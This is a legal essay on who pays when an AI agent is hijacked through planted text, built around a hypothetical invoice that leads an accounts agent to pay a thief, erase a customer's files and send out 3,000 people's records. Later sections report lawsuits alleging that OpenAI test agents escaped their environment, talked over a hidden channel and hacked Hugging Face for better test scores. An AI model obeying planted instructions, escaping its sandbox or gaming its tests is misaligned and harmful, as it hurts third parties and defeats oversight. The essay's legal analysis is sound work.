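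The best-known verdict so far did not depend on whether platforms are products. In *K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms*, a 20-year-old Californian alleged that features such as endless scrolling and autoplay had caused addiction and depression. Meta replied that its choices about what to show users were protected speech. Judge Carolyn Kuhl let the jury consider those choices as the company's own conduct, and on 25 March 2026 the jury found for the claimant. The law firm Epstein Becker Green describes this as a jury applying "product liability logic" to an algorithm, but that description is loose. According to McWaters and Stubblefield (2026), in *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law*, the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing and operating their platforms, and the California court had allowed the negligence claim when it refused to call platforms products.

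The verdict helps claimants in hijacked-agent cases because it shows that a jury can fault a software design without any ruling that software is a product. But K.G.M. claimed personal injury, which negligence law has always covered, and nobody in D's case was injured.

In *Nippon Life Insurance v. OpenAI*, filed in a federal court in Illinois on 4 March 2026, the insurer alleges that someone used ChatGPT to conduct a lawsuit without a lawyer. It argues that OpenAI is liable for interference with a contract, abuse of process and practising law without a licence. The insurer presents OpenAI as the provider of a professional service and points out that ChatGPT could pass the bar examination, although no state has admitted it to practise. The case was still in its early stages in April 2026.

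The choice of claims makes sense for an insurer whose loss is financial. Interference with a contract and abuse of process protect financial and procedural interests, so the insurer need not show physical damage. But these claims fit D's case poorly because they generally require the defendant to have interfered or misused the process intentionally. The thief intended to take D's money, but M and P were at worst careless.

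Claimants still argue that AI systems are products. In February 2026 the California courts grouped a set of lawsuits against OpenAI under the title "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases". McWaters and Stubblefield, whose firm represents companies in product cases, take the title as a sign that courts are receptive to the argument, though it does not decide whether ChatGPT is a product. Some proposed laws would settle the question by defining AI systems as products. Such a law would help D less than it might expect, because product law has its own limit on recovery for financial loss.

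### Why careless firms rarely pay for purely financial loss

American courts protect people's bodies and property against carelessness much more fully than their finances. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article by Yale law professor Ramakrishnan, traces this limit, known as the economic-loss rule, through two decisions. In *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), a dry dock damaged a steamboat's propeller. The company that had hired the boat lost the use of it but could not recover from the dock because the company did not own the propeller. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants carelessly audited a client, and a lender who relied on their report lost money. New York's highest court rejected the lender's negligence claim because the lender had no contract or other special relationship with the accountants.

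Courts compensate financial losses that follow from damage to the claimant's own body or property. If a defective machine burns down a workshop, the owner can claim for the building and for the business lost while it is rebuilt. Product liability law works the same way, except that the damage must be to something other than the product itself. A buyer whose machine merely breaks has a contract claim against the seller instead.

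One reason for the rule is that financial loss spreads easily. When a bridge collapses, only the people on it are injured, but every shop on the far side loses money. Similarly, if a new attack worked on M's model, thieves could use it against thousands of companies in one night, and M's liability would depend on how much money strangers had connected to their agents. The other reason is that businesses can price financial risk by contract before anything goes wrong. That reason applies to D and P, who signed a contract, but hardly at all to C.

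### D's stolen $400,000

D's claim is the largest but probably the weakest in tort. The thief took money from a bank account but damaged none of D's property. A court would probably limit D to its contract remedies against P, because D had the chance to bargain over this risk in that contract. D has no contract with M, never relied on anything M told it, and has no other special relationship with M, so its position resembles the lender's in *Ultramares*.

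D could argue that its loss is different because its own money was stolen, much as if a faulty lock had let a burglar into its office. The lender, by contrast, chose to part with its money, and the company that hired the steamboat lost only the benefit of somebody else's property. But D's bank balance is a debt that the bank owes it, and the transfer reduced that debt without breaking anything. A court that wanted to help D could call the theft an invasion of property, but that would stretch the category.

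Ramakrishnan considers a similar case, in which a model defrauds an innocent person to keep its user's online business profitable. Ramakrishnan finds it obvious that a careless developer should pay, and equally clear that existing doctrine does not require it to. Suppose a famous stock trader also trains parrots, and one escapes and appears to give market tips. Someone who buys shares on those tips and loses money has no claim against the trader, even if the trader could have foreseen the loss. Existing law provides no basis for treating the fraudulent model differently from the parrot.

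Unless a court treats D's lost money as damaged property, D cannot recover the $400,000 from M in tort, however poor M's training and warnings were. D's remaining claim is against P, under the contract terms D accepted.

### C's erased files

C has the better claim, although its loss is smaller and it has no relationship with anyone but D. If the files were C's property, the agent destroyed property, and the $90,000 spent restoring them resembles a repair bill. C could then also claim for any business it lost while the files were missing. The files are also clearly separate from the product, so the rule against tort claims for products that damage only themselves does not bar the claim.

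The dispute is whether data is the kind of property that product and negligence law protect. C can argue that deleting or overwriting a file changes the physical state of a disk, and that a customer whose records have vanished is as badly off as one whose paper archive has burned. The defendant can argue that the disk still works perfectly and only information has been lost. Federal judges have split over the same question in insurance disputes. In 2000 a trial judge in Arizona held that a computer distributor had suffered physical damage when a power cut wiped programming from its machines. In 2003 an appeals court held that data and software were not tangible property, so America Online's insurer did not have to defend it against customers who said its program had damaged their software. Both courts were interpreting insurance policies, and a court deciding a tort claim need not follow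 either.

C faces a further difficulty because its files were in D's systems. If the court looks for physical damage, the disk that changed belongs to D or to D's cloud provider. C then resembles the company that hired the steamboat, which lost money because somebody else's property was harmed. To avoid this comparison, C has to persuade the court that the files themselves were its property, wherever they were stored.

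In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a malfunctioning model repeatedly enters a company's online database, and the company spends heavily on investigating and protecting itself. The article concludes that tort law gives the company nothing, but the example assumes that the model caused no tangible harm or data loss. C did lose data, so it has an argument that the company in the example lacks. If the agent had only read C's files, and C had spent the same $90,000 finding out what it had seen, C would probably recover nothing from P or M.

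The European Union has reduced this uncertainty by listing the destruction of some data as compensable damage in its new product rules. In the United States, a judge would have to decide C's case from general principles.

### The copied records and the MOVEit lawsuits

The 3,000 people whose records the thief took suffered no property damage, and negligence law compensates distress only in narrow circumstances. A strict liability claim would probably fail even if a court accepted that the agent was a product. They would do better to claim in negligence, where claimants in data-breach cases have made progress against both the firms that held their data and the firms that wrote the software.

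MOVEit is a program from Progress Software that organisations use to send each other large files. In May 2023 criminals exploited a flaw in it to steal personal data from organisations around the world, and few of the people affected had heard of Progress. The flaw allowed an SQL injection, in which an attacker sends crafted input that a database carries out as a command, so the attack closely resembled the one on D.

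They sued Progress, as well as the firms that ran MOVEit (which the court calls direct users) and companies that had passed their customers' data to those firms. Judge Allison Burroughs is handling the cases together in a federal court in Massachusetts. In July 2025 she ruled on the defendants' requests to dismiss a test complaint, and claims against each group survived. *Court Responds to Defendants’ Requests to Dismiss Bellwether Complaint* (2025), by Hagens Berman, one of the law firms leading the case for the claimants, reports that the judge found it plausible that the firms running MOVEit owed the claimants reasonable care in protecting their data and had not taken it. The parties then began exchanging evidence.

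An earlier lawsuit in California dealt more directly with the software maker's duty. Criminals had exploited weaknesses in a file-transfer program that Accellion sold to organisations, not to the people whose information passed through it. In October 2024 a federal judge refused to dismiss those people's negligence claim, holding that they had plausibly alleged that Accellion owed them a duty of care, according to Inside Class Actions' *California Federal Court Finds Plaintiffs Plausibly Alleged That Cloud Solution Company Owed* (2024). As in the Massachusetts ruling, the judge assumed that the claimants' allegations were true.

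In the invented case, D is in the direct users' position. It collected the records, decided where to keep them and gave the agent access, so the 3,000 people have a strong argument that D owed them a duty. P is in Accellion's position if its software was built to handle personal data, as an accounts agent almost certainly is. M's position is less like Accellion's. M would argue that a file-transfer program exists to protect files in transit, whereas its model is only asked to produce text. That argument is weaker if M hosts the model, because the records then passed through M's own servers as the agent read them.

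These rulings are hard to reconcile with *Ultramares* unless the claimants suffered more than a financial loss or had a special relationship with the defendant. A firm that holds people's records can fairly be said to have such a relationship with them, since they depend on its care and cannot check it. This fits D better than P or M. The 3,000 people would also need a concrete injury to sue in federal court. A criminal took their records, so they have a stronger claim to such an injury than the Jeep buyers, whose cars nobody had hacked.

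Even a successful claim may bring each person very little. Law360's page on the MOVEit litigation reports that in April 2026 Bank of America and the accounting firm EY proposed to pay $2.5 million to nearly 200,000 people, about $13 each before lawyers' fees. At that rate the people in D's case would share about $40,000, a tenth of what the thief took from D. A small family-owned bank in Nebraska agreed in March to pay $2.4 million, so a firm's size is a poor guide to how much it will pay. In both settlements, the companies paying had held or shared the data. Settlements don't establish liability, but these suggest that claimants find it easiest to pursue such companies.

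### Ramakrishnan's duty to prevent an agent's wrongdoing

For losses like D's, Ramakrishnan proposes a new duty in negligence. Developers would have to take reasonable care not to create and release agents that do things which would be crimes or intentional wrongs, such as fraud, if a comparable human did them. The claimant would still have to show carelessness, for instance that the developer never tested for the behaviour. Other firms in the supply chain might owe narrower duties, perhaps covering only gross negligence or recklessness.

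The article defends the duty partly by arguing that developers have promised governments to guard against such behaviour, and that governments may have held back from regulating because of those promises. It also argues that the developer is close to the wrong because it made the agent and its dispositions. The nearest precedent is *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court let a fraud victim sue an investment bank for negligently supervising the employee responsible. The dissent objected that this was a textbook case of pure economic loss. The majority emphasised that the bank knew or should have known this employee was a particular risk. D could make a similar argument from M's own test results, which would show how often M's model obeyed planted text.

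The main objection to any such duty is that it would make too many people liable. Ramakrishnan accepts this objection to a general duty not to help others commit fraud, which would let victims sue a programming teacher whose student became a thief. Tying the duty to the agent's own misconduct is meant to keep it narrow.

That limit is a problem in a hijacking, because an agent that has been fooled may have done nothing comparable to a crime. A bookkeeper who pays a false invoice in good faith is a victim of the fraud. If the planted text in D's invoice looked like a supplier's change of bank details, the agent behaved like that bookkeeper, and the proposed duty would not obviously cover the $400,000. It would be much harder to excuse a bookkeeper who deleted a customer's files and sent 3,000 people's records to a stranger because of a note in an invoice. The duty might therefore cover the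 smaller losses but not the largest. Ramakrishnan does favour liability in a related privacy case, where a model publishes intimate information it received in confidence, but admits that the duty could be expensive for developers and that the existing privacy wrong requires recklessness.

A court could extend the duty to agents that are easily tricked, since their developers made them that way. But the court could then no longer rely on the comparison with crime, and it would come close to holding developers liable for every financial loss that a careless design allows, which the economic-loss rule exists to prevent.

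### Proof by malfunction

Ramakrishnan also proposes reducing the evidence needed to prove that a developer was careless. In many states, a buyer whose product fails in an obviously wrong way, such as a new car whose brakes fail on the drive home, can take a defect claim to the jury without showing exactly what was defective. Negligence law has an older equivalent, *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), for accidents that do not ordinarily happen unless someone was careless. Ramakrishnan would apply the same reasoning to models. If a model did something that would be seriously unlawful for a human, or broke a clear expectation of safety, the jury could find the developer careless without expert evidence about the model's training.

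This would help claimants because most people who understand frontier models work for the developers, used to work for them or depend on them for access. D could show the jury the invoice and the bank transfer, and leave M to explain what happened. M could still win, since the doctrine only lets the claimant's case reach the jury.

The objection in hijacking cases is that the event does not clearly point to carelessness. Even Fable 5.1 obeyed some of the planted text in Gray Swan's tests, so a single theft is equally consistent with a developer that did everything reasonable, a platform that left out a payment hold, or a deployer that switched one off. A brake failure on a new car has fewer innocent explanations. D's best answer is the second of Ramakrishnan's tests, because anyone would expect an accounts agent not to take orders from a supplier's invoice. But that expectation is about the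 finished agent, which P designed, and Ramakrishnan's doctrine is aimed at the model's developer. A court would have to extend the doctrine to platforms before it gave D much help against P.

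## The deployer's responsibility for what its agent does

A victim usually turns to the deployer first. C knows D's name, has a contract with D and gave D its files, but may never learn which platform or model ran the accounts agent. D also chose the agent's permissions. Strict product liability falls on firms that sell or distribute products, and D only used its agent. This holds even if D was the agent's final assembler because its staff built it from a general toolkit. C therefore has to rely on its contract, show that D was careless, or argue that the agent's acts were D's own.

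C's simplest claim against D is for breach of contract, because breach does not usually depend on fault. If D promised to keep C's files safe and its agent erased them, D broke the promise no matter who gave the instruction, though the contract may excuse or cap D's liability for the loss. In claims outside contract, the thief's role matters more.

### When the agent's act counts as the deployer's own

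In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, held the airline liable for what its chatbot told a customer. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot on Air Canada's website told him he could buy a ticket immediately and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The chatbot linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and argued it was not liable for what the chatbot had said. The tribunal member called this a "remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's own website. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The airline had to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

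A German court reached a similar result in 2026 when it treated the AI summaries in Google's search results as Google's own. That case is a little closer to a hijacking, because Google's model writes the summaries from other people's pages. But Google chose to publish summaries based on those pages, whereas a firm whose agent is hijacked hasn't chosen to carry out the hijacker's orders.

In both disputes the company's own system had made a mistake. When an outsider has planted the message, a customer who relied on it can invoke apparent authority, an American rule that makes a business liable for the acts of someone it has led others to believe speaks for it, even if that person is secretly acting against it. In 1982 the U.S. Supreme Court applied the rule to an engineering society whose volunteer officials had misused its name to harm a competitor. In the test attack on bunq's assistant,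 the fraudulent message appeared inside the bank's own app, where customers had good reason to trust it. A customer who lost money that way could argue that the bank had led them to believe the message was its own.

C cannot use that argument because the agent told C nothing. It can say only that D's software erased its files, which does not establish that D was at fault. The American Law Institute's 2006 Restatement on agency law treats a computer program as the instrument of the person who uses it. A malfunction, even one that nobody anticipated, has the same legal consequences as the malfunction of any other tool. For example, a driver who hits another car because the brakes failed without warning is not normally liable unless the driver was careless about the brakes.

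### If the thief had fooled a clerk

An employer must pay for harm that an employee carelessly causes while doing the job, even if the employer chose, trained and supervised that employee well. So if a thief tricked D's bookkeeper into erasing C's files, C would need to prove only that the bookkeeper had been careless. If the fraud would have deceived even a careful bookkeeper, C would have only its contract claim. The thief's involvement does not end D's liability, because a bookkeeper who believes a false message is still trying to do D's work.

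If courts treated the agent like that bookkeeper, D would often be liable, because a careful employee would not have obeyed the invoice. If courts treat the agent as a tool, C must show that D itself was careless in choosing it, setting it up or watching it. So if D has done everything a sensible business would do and the agent obeys the thief anyway, D is liable only under the employee approach.

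A good argument for the employee approach is that a business that replaces its clerks with software gets the savings, and its customers should not lose a protection they had when people did the work. But an employer's liability depends on an employee's own wrong, and software has no duty of care to breach. A court would have to ask what a careful human would have done with the same invoice, which is an awkward test because the software reads text hidden from people. Current law is closer to the tool approach, so C's lawyers would be unwise to rely only on the comparison with a clerk.

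### Carelessness in granting access

The thief's involvement does least to weaken a claim that D was itself careless, because the carelessness consists of leaving the agent open to strangers. Judge Learned Hand gave a well-known formula for carelessness in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. A party is careless if it skips a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size.

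Suppose an accounts agent with D's settings has a 1 in 200 chance each year of a hijacking like this one. C's expected loss is then $90,000 divided by 200, or $450 a year. Taking away the agent's power to delete customer files would cost D almost nothing, so leaving it in place was careless. The expected loss from the payment is $400,000 divided by 200, or $2,000 a year, while a clerk who spent ten minutes a week approving large payments, at $35 an hour, would cost about $300 a year. On these figures D should also have kept the hold on large payments. But the $400,000 was D's own money, so that failure matters mainly when D sues P, which will argue that D contributed to its own loss.

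The probability is the weak point of the calculation, because nobody has reliable figures for how often thieves hijack ordinary agents that handle accounts. A jury would more likely hear about the accepted precautions than about a calculation. The six cyber-security agencies' advice to keep permissions to the minimum would be useful evidence, as would any setup guide from P that D had ignored, though neither binds a court. D could answer that it had used P's default settings and that a business with no security staff may reasonably trust them. That answer is fair for a small firm that bought a finished agent, but poor for a firm whose own engineers connected the agent to the customer files.

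D is easier to criticise for removing a confirmation step than for never having had one, because someone at D decided to remove it and probably left a record. D can still be liable if it kept the step. If a clerk approved the deletion without reading it, C can rely on the clerk's carelessness under the ordinary rule that employers are liable for their employees' negligence, and does not need to argue about the software.

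### Duties over the copied records

Blaming the thief's instruction is a weak defence for D against claims by the 3,000 people, because data-protection law requires businesses to guard against theft. California's consumer privacy statute lets residents sue a business when someone steals certain unencrypted personal details because the business did not maintain reasonable security. They can claim between $107 and $799 each without proving financial loss. If all 3,000 people were Californians and the statute covered D, the total would be between $321,000 and about $2.4 million. The lower figure is about eight times what they would share at the rate of the Bank of America settlement.

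D may fall outside the statute, which applies mainly to businesses with annual revenue above about $26.6 million and to large traders in personal data. The statute also covers only sensitive combinations of data, such as a name with a social security number or a bank account number with its password, so a list of names and addresses would not qualify. Even if the statute does not apply, state laws would generally require D to tell people if their sensitive records were stolen, and those people could still sue for negligence.

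European law puts more of the burden on the firm. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on claims against Bulgaria's tax agency, from which hackers had stolen the data of millions of people. The court held that a theft does not by itself prove that security was inadequate, but that the organisation holding the data must prove it was adequate. To avoid liability for damage done by criminals, the organisation must show that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage. A person's well-founded fear that their data will be misused can count as damage.

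If D had customers in Europe, it would therefore have to explain why an agent that pays invoices could open and send personal records. It could blame P's software, but D chose P and decided what the agent could read. D's best evidence would be that it had limited the agent to the records each invoice required, but the theft of 3,000 people's records suggests that it had not.

### Why D's bank may not refund the $400,000

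Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that every American state has adopted, governs business wire transfers and many other electronic payments between firms. The first question under Article 4A is whether the customer authorised the payment order, directly or through someone whose acts bind the customer. If D's bookkeeper had fallen for the false invoice and ordered the transfer, D would have authorised it, and the deception alone would not make the bank liable.

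D can argue that its agent is different because D told it to pay genuine suppliers, and this order came from the thief. The bank will reply that D gave the agent power to send payments, and that the bank cannot see why the agent sent one. Even if a court accepts D's argument, D could still lose, because Article 4A makes some unauthorised orders effective. The customer bears the loss if it and the bank agreed on a security procedure for checking orders, the procedure was commercially reasonable, and the bank proves that it followed the procedure and acted in good faith. The agent logged in with valid credentials, so the order would have passed any check that tests only the sender's identity.

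Whether a procedure is commercially reasonable depends on the customer's size, its usual payments, what other banks do and what alternatives the bank offered. The last factor mattered in *Choice Escrow and Land Title v. BancorpSouth Bank* (2014). Thieves infected a Choice Escrow employee's computer and sent $440,000 of the company's money to Cyprus. The bank had offered a setting that required two people to approve each payment, but the company had declined it, and a federal appeals court put the loss on the company. If D's bank had offered the same setting and D had refused it so that the agent could work alone, D would be in much the same position.

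Banks sometimes lose such cases. In *Patco Construction v. People's United Bank* (2012), thieves used stolen credentials to order about $589,000 in transfers from a builder's account, and the bank blocked or recovered about $243,000. The bank's software had marked the payments as very high risk, but the bank neither acted on the scores nor told the customer. Another federal appeals court held that this procedure was not commercially reasonable. D should therefore ask what risk score its bank gave to a first payment of $400,000 to an unknown account.

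Article 4A gives D one more way to shift the loss back to the bank, but it is narrow. D would have to prove that the order did not come, even indirectly, from anyone it had entrusted with its payments or anyone who got in through its systems. D's lack of fault makes no difference. D would struggle to meet this test because the thief reached the bank through D's mailbox and agent, and D had also entrusted P with the connection.

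It would also not help D that the invoice named a real supplier. If the name and account number on a payment order do not match, the receiving bank may generally go by the number unless it knows of the mismatch. D could have protected itself with a written instruction, accepted by its bank, to refuse payments to new accounts without a telephone call. If the bank ignored that instruction, it could not treat the payment as D's.

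### Consumers have more protection

D's account is for business, so D does not get the stronger protection that Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers from personal accounts, gives consumers. The rule limits a consumer's loss from unauthorised transfers to $50 if the consumer reports a lost or stolen card or password within two business days of discovering it. After that the limit is generally $500, although consumers who leave a fraudulent transfer on their statement unreported for more than 60 days can lose more. The bank has to prove that a transfer was authorised, and it cannot make consumers bear more of the loss because they were careless.

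It is uncertain how the rule applies when a consumer's agent is hijacked. A transfer is unauthorised if a person other than the consumer started it without actual authority and the consumer gained nothing from it. The consumer would argue that the thief started the transfer by planting the instruction, much as a thief does by using a stolen password. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency in charge of the rule, said in 2021 guidance that a transfer is unauthorised when a fraudster tricks a consumer into revealing a password and then uses it to make the transfer.

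The bank could reply that the agent is the consumer's own tool, so the consumer started the transfer, as when someone is deceived into sending money themselves. It could also rely on an exception for a person to whom the consumer has given the means of access. If I give my card and code to a friend who takes out more than we agreed, the bank need not refund me unless I had already told it to stop accepting the friend's transactions. A bank could argue that the company running the agent is in the same position as the friend.

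The consumer has the better case if a thief controlled the payment, because the exception concerns people the consumer chose to trust, and the thief was not one of them. The argument is much weaker if the agent just bought the wrong thing. Until a court or the agency decides, a consumer who connects an agent to a bank account cannot be sure that the $50 limit applies.

### California's bar on blaming the AI

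In California, a deployer sued over harm allegedly caused by its AI agent may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, passed as AB 316, has barred that defence since 1 January 2026. It applies to a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI system, according to the text quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The bar would therefore also cover the model developer, and probably the agent platform, which is likely to have done at least one of the three.

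The section removes a defence but does not create a claim. C would still have to prove a breach of contract, carelessness or some other wrong, and a loss that the law compensates. The section preserves other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. D could argue that the thief caused the loss, that nobody in its position could have foreseen the attack, or that P's design was to blame.

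AB 316 therefore matters less when an agent is hijacked than when it goes wrong by itself. D's likely defence is that a criminal gave the order, which is an argument about causation, not autonomy. The section would matter if D claimed that it was not responsible because the model had autonomously treated an invoice as a command, without anyone at D knowing. D could still use the same facts to argue that the attack was unforeseeable, so judges will have to separate that permitted argument from the forbidden one about autonomy.

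### The lawsuits over the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, filed the first of two main lawsuits on 29 September. Constantin's *OpenAI is sued over the rogue agents that hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that, according to LASST's complaint, about 1,200 agents communicated through a hidden channel and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents were looking for data that would improve their test scores, and OpenAI had run the tests without the classifiers that normally stop dangerous hacking. ABC News' *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that the agents allegedly stole credentials and uploaded malicious files.

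LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer-crime statute, which prohibits knowingly accessing a computer without permission. It sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a claimant challenge a business practice because it breaks some other law. Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, is not a party to the suit. To show that the attack harmed it too, LASST says it had to divert staff and money to respond. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023.

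The hard part for LASST is proving that OpenAI acted "knowingly". LASST says that OpenAI's staff caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Its evidence includes OpenAI's decisions to turn off the safeguards and to give the agents tasks that they could not solve as intended. LASST also cites AB 316 to stop OpenAI from arguing that the agents acted alone. But AB 316 does not establish knowledge, so LASST still has to show that people at the company had it. LASST is asking for an injunction (a court order) forbidding unauthorised access by OpenAI or its agents, and is not seeking damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

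California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The complaint also alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days, that OpenAI had missed or ignored earlier signs of escaped agents, that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, and that it has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over the rogue AI agents that hacked Hugging Face* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that some agents reached other organisations' employee records, which included names, birth dates and addresses.

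Bonta claims that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about its safeguards, and that it created a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with the safety or comfort of a whole community. Neither claim requires proof that Hugging Face's data was property or that a model is a product. The state wants an injunction, repayment of money that people lost, surrender of profits and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities, the penalties would total $400,000. The total could be much larger if the court counted each person misled as a violation.

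*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and strengthened its safeguards, and that the suit singled it out over a problem at every major AI lab. The last point is a weak defence to a charge of carelessness. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Hand held that tugboat owners could be careless for not carrying radios even though most of the industry did not. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that safety testers such as the non-profit METR have told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them. A court could find these safeguards inadequate too, even if they are common.

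Both cases are at an early stage, and no court has tested the allegations. In a third case, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four non-profits are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same law.

These suits could help settle how much a company must know about its agents' conduct before a court attributes that conduct to the company. They could also give judges a first chance to interpret AB 316. Bonta's theory of foreseeability would also apply to some deployers, because a business that switches off the payment hold despite knowing that agents can obey planted text has removed a safeguard against a known danger.

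The suits by LASST and Bonta cannot settle who pays when an outsider takes control of an agent, because no outsider had hijacked OpenAI's agents. OpenAI trained the models, ran the agents and set up the tests, so it was developer, platform and deployer at once and cannot blame another firm in the chain or a thief. Neither suit asks the court to compensate Hugging Face for its full losses, and the penalties in Bonta's case would go to the public authorities. Even if LASST and the state won completely, it would still be unclear whether C could collect its $90,000 from D.

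## The attacker's crime and the division of the loss

D, P and M can each answer C's claim by blaming the thief. A crime that follows someone's carelessness sometimes relieves the careless person of liability, and lawyers then call the crime a superseding cause. If that argument succeeds, C collects nothing. If it fails, a court still has to decide how much each firm pays and who bears the share of a thief whom nobody can find.

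### When a crime relieves the careless party

A claimant in negligence has to show that the loss would not have happened without the defendant's conduct, and that the conduct and the loss are connected closely enough for the law to hold the defendant responsible. Courts call the second requirement proximate cause, and superseding cause is an argument about it. D could accept that its agent would not have erased C's files without the power to do so, and still argue that the thief's crime broke the connection between D's conduct and the loss.

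Under section 448 of the second Restatement of Torts, a third person's crime is a superseding cause, which relieves the defendant of liability even if its carelessness gave the criminal the opportunity. The exception is where the defendant realised, or should have realised, that it might create such an opportunity and that someone might take it. Under section 449, a crime also does not relieve the defendant of liability if the likelihood of that crime was one of the hazards that made the conduct careless. For example, a burglary does not excuse a watchman who slept on duty, because his job was to guard against burglars.

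The American Law Institute's newer Restatement, published in 2010, drops the term. Its section 34 limits liability to harm that results from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. This leads to much the same results, according to Open Casebook, a collection of teaching materials. Suppose P's only failing was to let invoice text reach the model unfiltered, and a thief stole D's money by bribing a clerk at D's bank. P would not be liable, because bribery is not one of the risks that made it careless to leave the text unfiltered.

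The notes to California's standard jury instruction, Justia's *CACI No. 433*, quote a 1979 appeals court's view that a crime is a superseding cause unless it was a particular and foreseeable hazard to a foreseeable class of people. C belongs to such a class if P knew that its agent would have access to customers' files.

### A stolen taxi and stolen payroll records

In the Connecticut Supreme Court case *Brenda Snell v. Norwalk Yellow Cab, Inc., et al* (2019), a taxi driver had left his cab unlocked, with the key in the ignition, at a housing complex in a high-crime area. Two teenagers who had been drinking and smoking marijuana took it for a joyride. One of them hit the car in front, tried to escape over the kerb and struck Snell, whose medical treatment cost millions of dollars.

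Snell sued the driver and the taxi company. The jury found that the driver was careless, that theft and unsafe driving were foreseeable, and that his carelessness was a proximate cause of her injuries. It also found that the accident was outside the scope of the risk he had created, so the defendants won. The state's highest court ordered a new trial because those answers contradict each other. In Connecticut, if a crime supersedes someone's carelessness, the carelessness is not a proximate cause of the injury. The court let the defendants raise this defence again at the new trial, but said it would fail if the type of harm was within the risk the driver had created.

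The defendants had argued that the theft mattered less than the flight along the pavement, which nobody could have foreseen. P could similarly argue that a diverted payment is foreseeable but that a thief who wipes a customer's files, for no obvious gain, is not. That would be reasonable if P's agent did not handle customers' files. But P gave an accounts agent the power to delete them, and Gray Swan's tests of AI models include attacks meant to destroy data.

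The Pennsylvania Supreme Court applied section 448 to a computer crime in *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018). According to the complaint, hackers stole personal and financial details of all 62,000 current and former employees of UPMC, a medical centre, and used them to file false tax returns. UPMC argued that it had merely possessed the data and that criminals had created the risk. The court disagreed, because UPMC had required its staff to hand over the information and had allegedly stored it on an internet-connected system without proper encryption, firewalls or login checks. A criminal might well exploit such weaknesses, so the hackers' crime did not end UPMC's duty. The court ruled before any evidence was presented, and the employees still had to prove their allegations.

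D is in much the same position towards the 3,000 people, since it collected their records and then let an agent that reads strangers' mail open those records. *Dittman* also helps those people because the court held that Pennsylvania's economic-loss rule does not bar a negligence claim for purely financial loss if the duty arises independently of any contract.

### An attack that vendors describe themselves

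Section 449 suits prompt injection well, because the firms that sell models and agents have described the crime in public. OpenAI has told ordinary users how a planted email could lead an agent to send their bank statements to an attacker. Anthropic publishes how often attacks designed to cause harms such as unintended payments succeed against its models. A firm that has published such material can hardly say that it did not expect attempted theft. The exact wording of the planted text matters little, even if it is new to every filter, because under the second Restatement a defendant can be liable without having foreseen how the harm would come about.

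M's publications are therefore its best evidence that it warned P, but also C's best evidence that M foresaw the crime. Section 449 only takes away a defence, though, so C still has to prove that M's model was defective or that M was careless.

The thief's crime may be a better defence for D than for P or M, because a small firm that bought a finished agent might not have known that invoices can contain instructions for the agent. The defence would fail if D should have known, for instance because P's setup screen explained the danger.

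### From percentages to dollars

Goldberg and Zipursky (2009), in their critique of the newer Restatement, argued that its provisions on other people's wrongdoing have to be read together with the rules for dividing fault. The figures in C's case illustrate why.

Under comparative fault, the jury assigns each responsible party a percentage of the fault, as the *Webb* jury did with the asbestos firms. A claimant who is partly to blame recovers less. Many states bar recovery once the claimant's share reaches 50 or 51 percent, and a few still follow contributory negligence, under which a claimant with any fault gets nothing.

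Suppose the jury assigns 40 percent of the fault to the thief, 30 percent to D, 20 percent to P, 10 percent to M and none to C. A real jury might divide the fault very differently.

Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share of the $90,000. D pays $27,000, P $18,000 and M $9,000, so C collects $54,000 and bears the thief's $36,000 share.

Under joint and several liability, C may collect the whole $90,000 from any one of the three firms. Suppose it chooses M, the richest. M can then bring claims for contribution against D and P to recover their shares. Since the thief cannot pay, the three firms must also cover his $36,000 share, which American courts and statutes usually divide in proportion to fault. D, P and M are to blame in the ratio 3 to 2 to 1, so they bear $45,000, $30,000 and $15,000 in total.

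*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu et al., 2026) traces the proportional method through several states. In one California case, a party went bankrupt, leaving two others with shares of 10 and 40 percent. The court treated those shares as 20 and 80 percent, refusing to split the shortfall equally. An equal split of the thief's share would have cost M $21,000 instead of $15,000.

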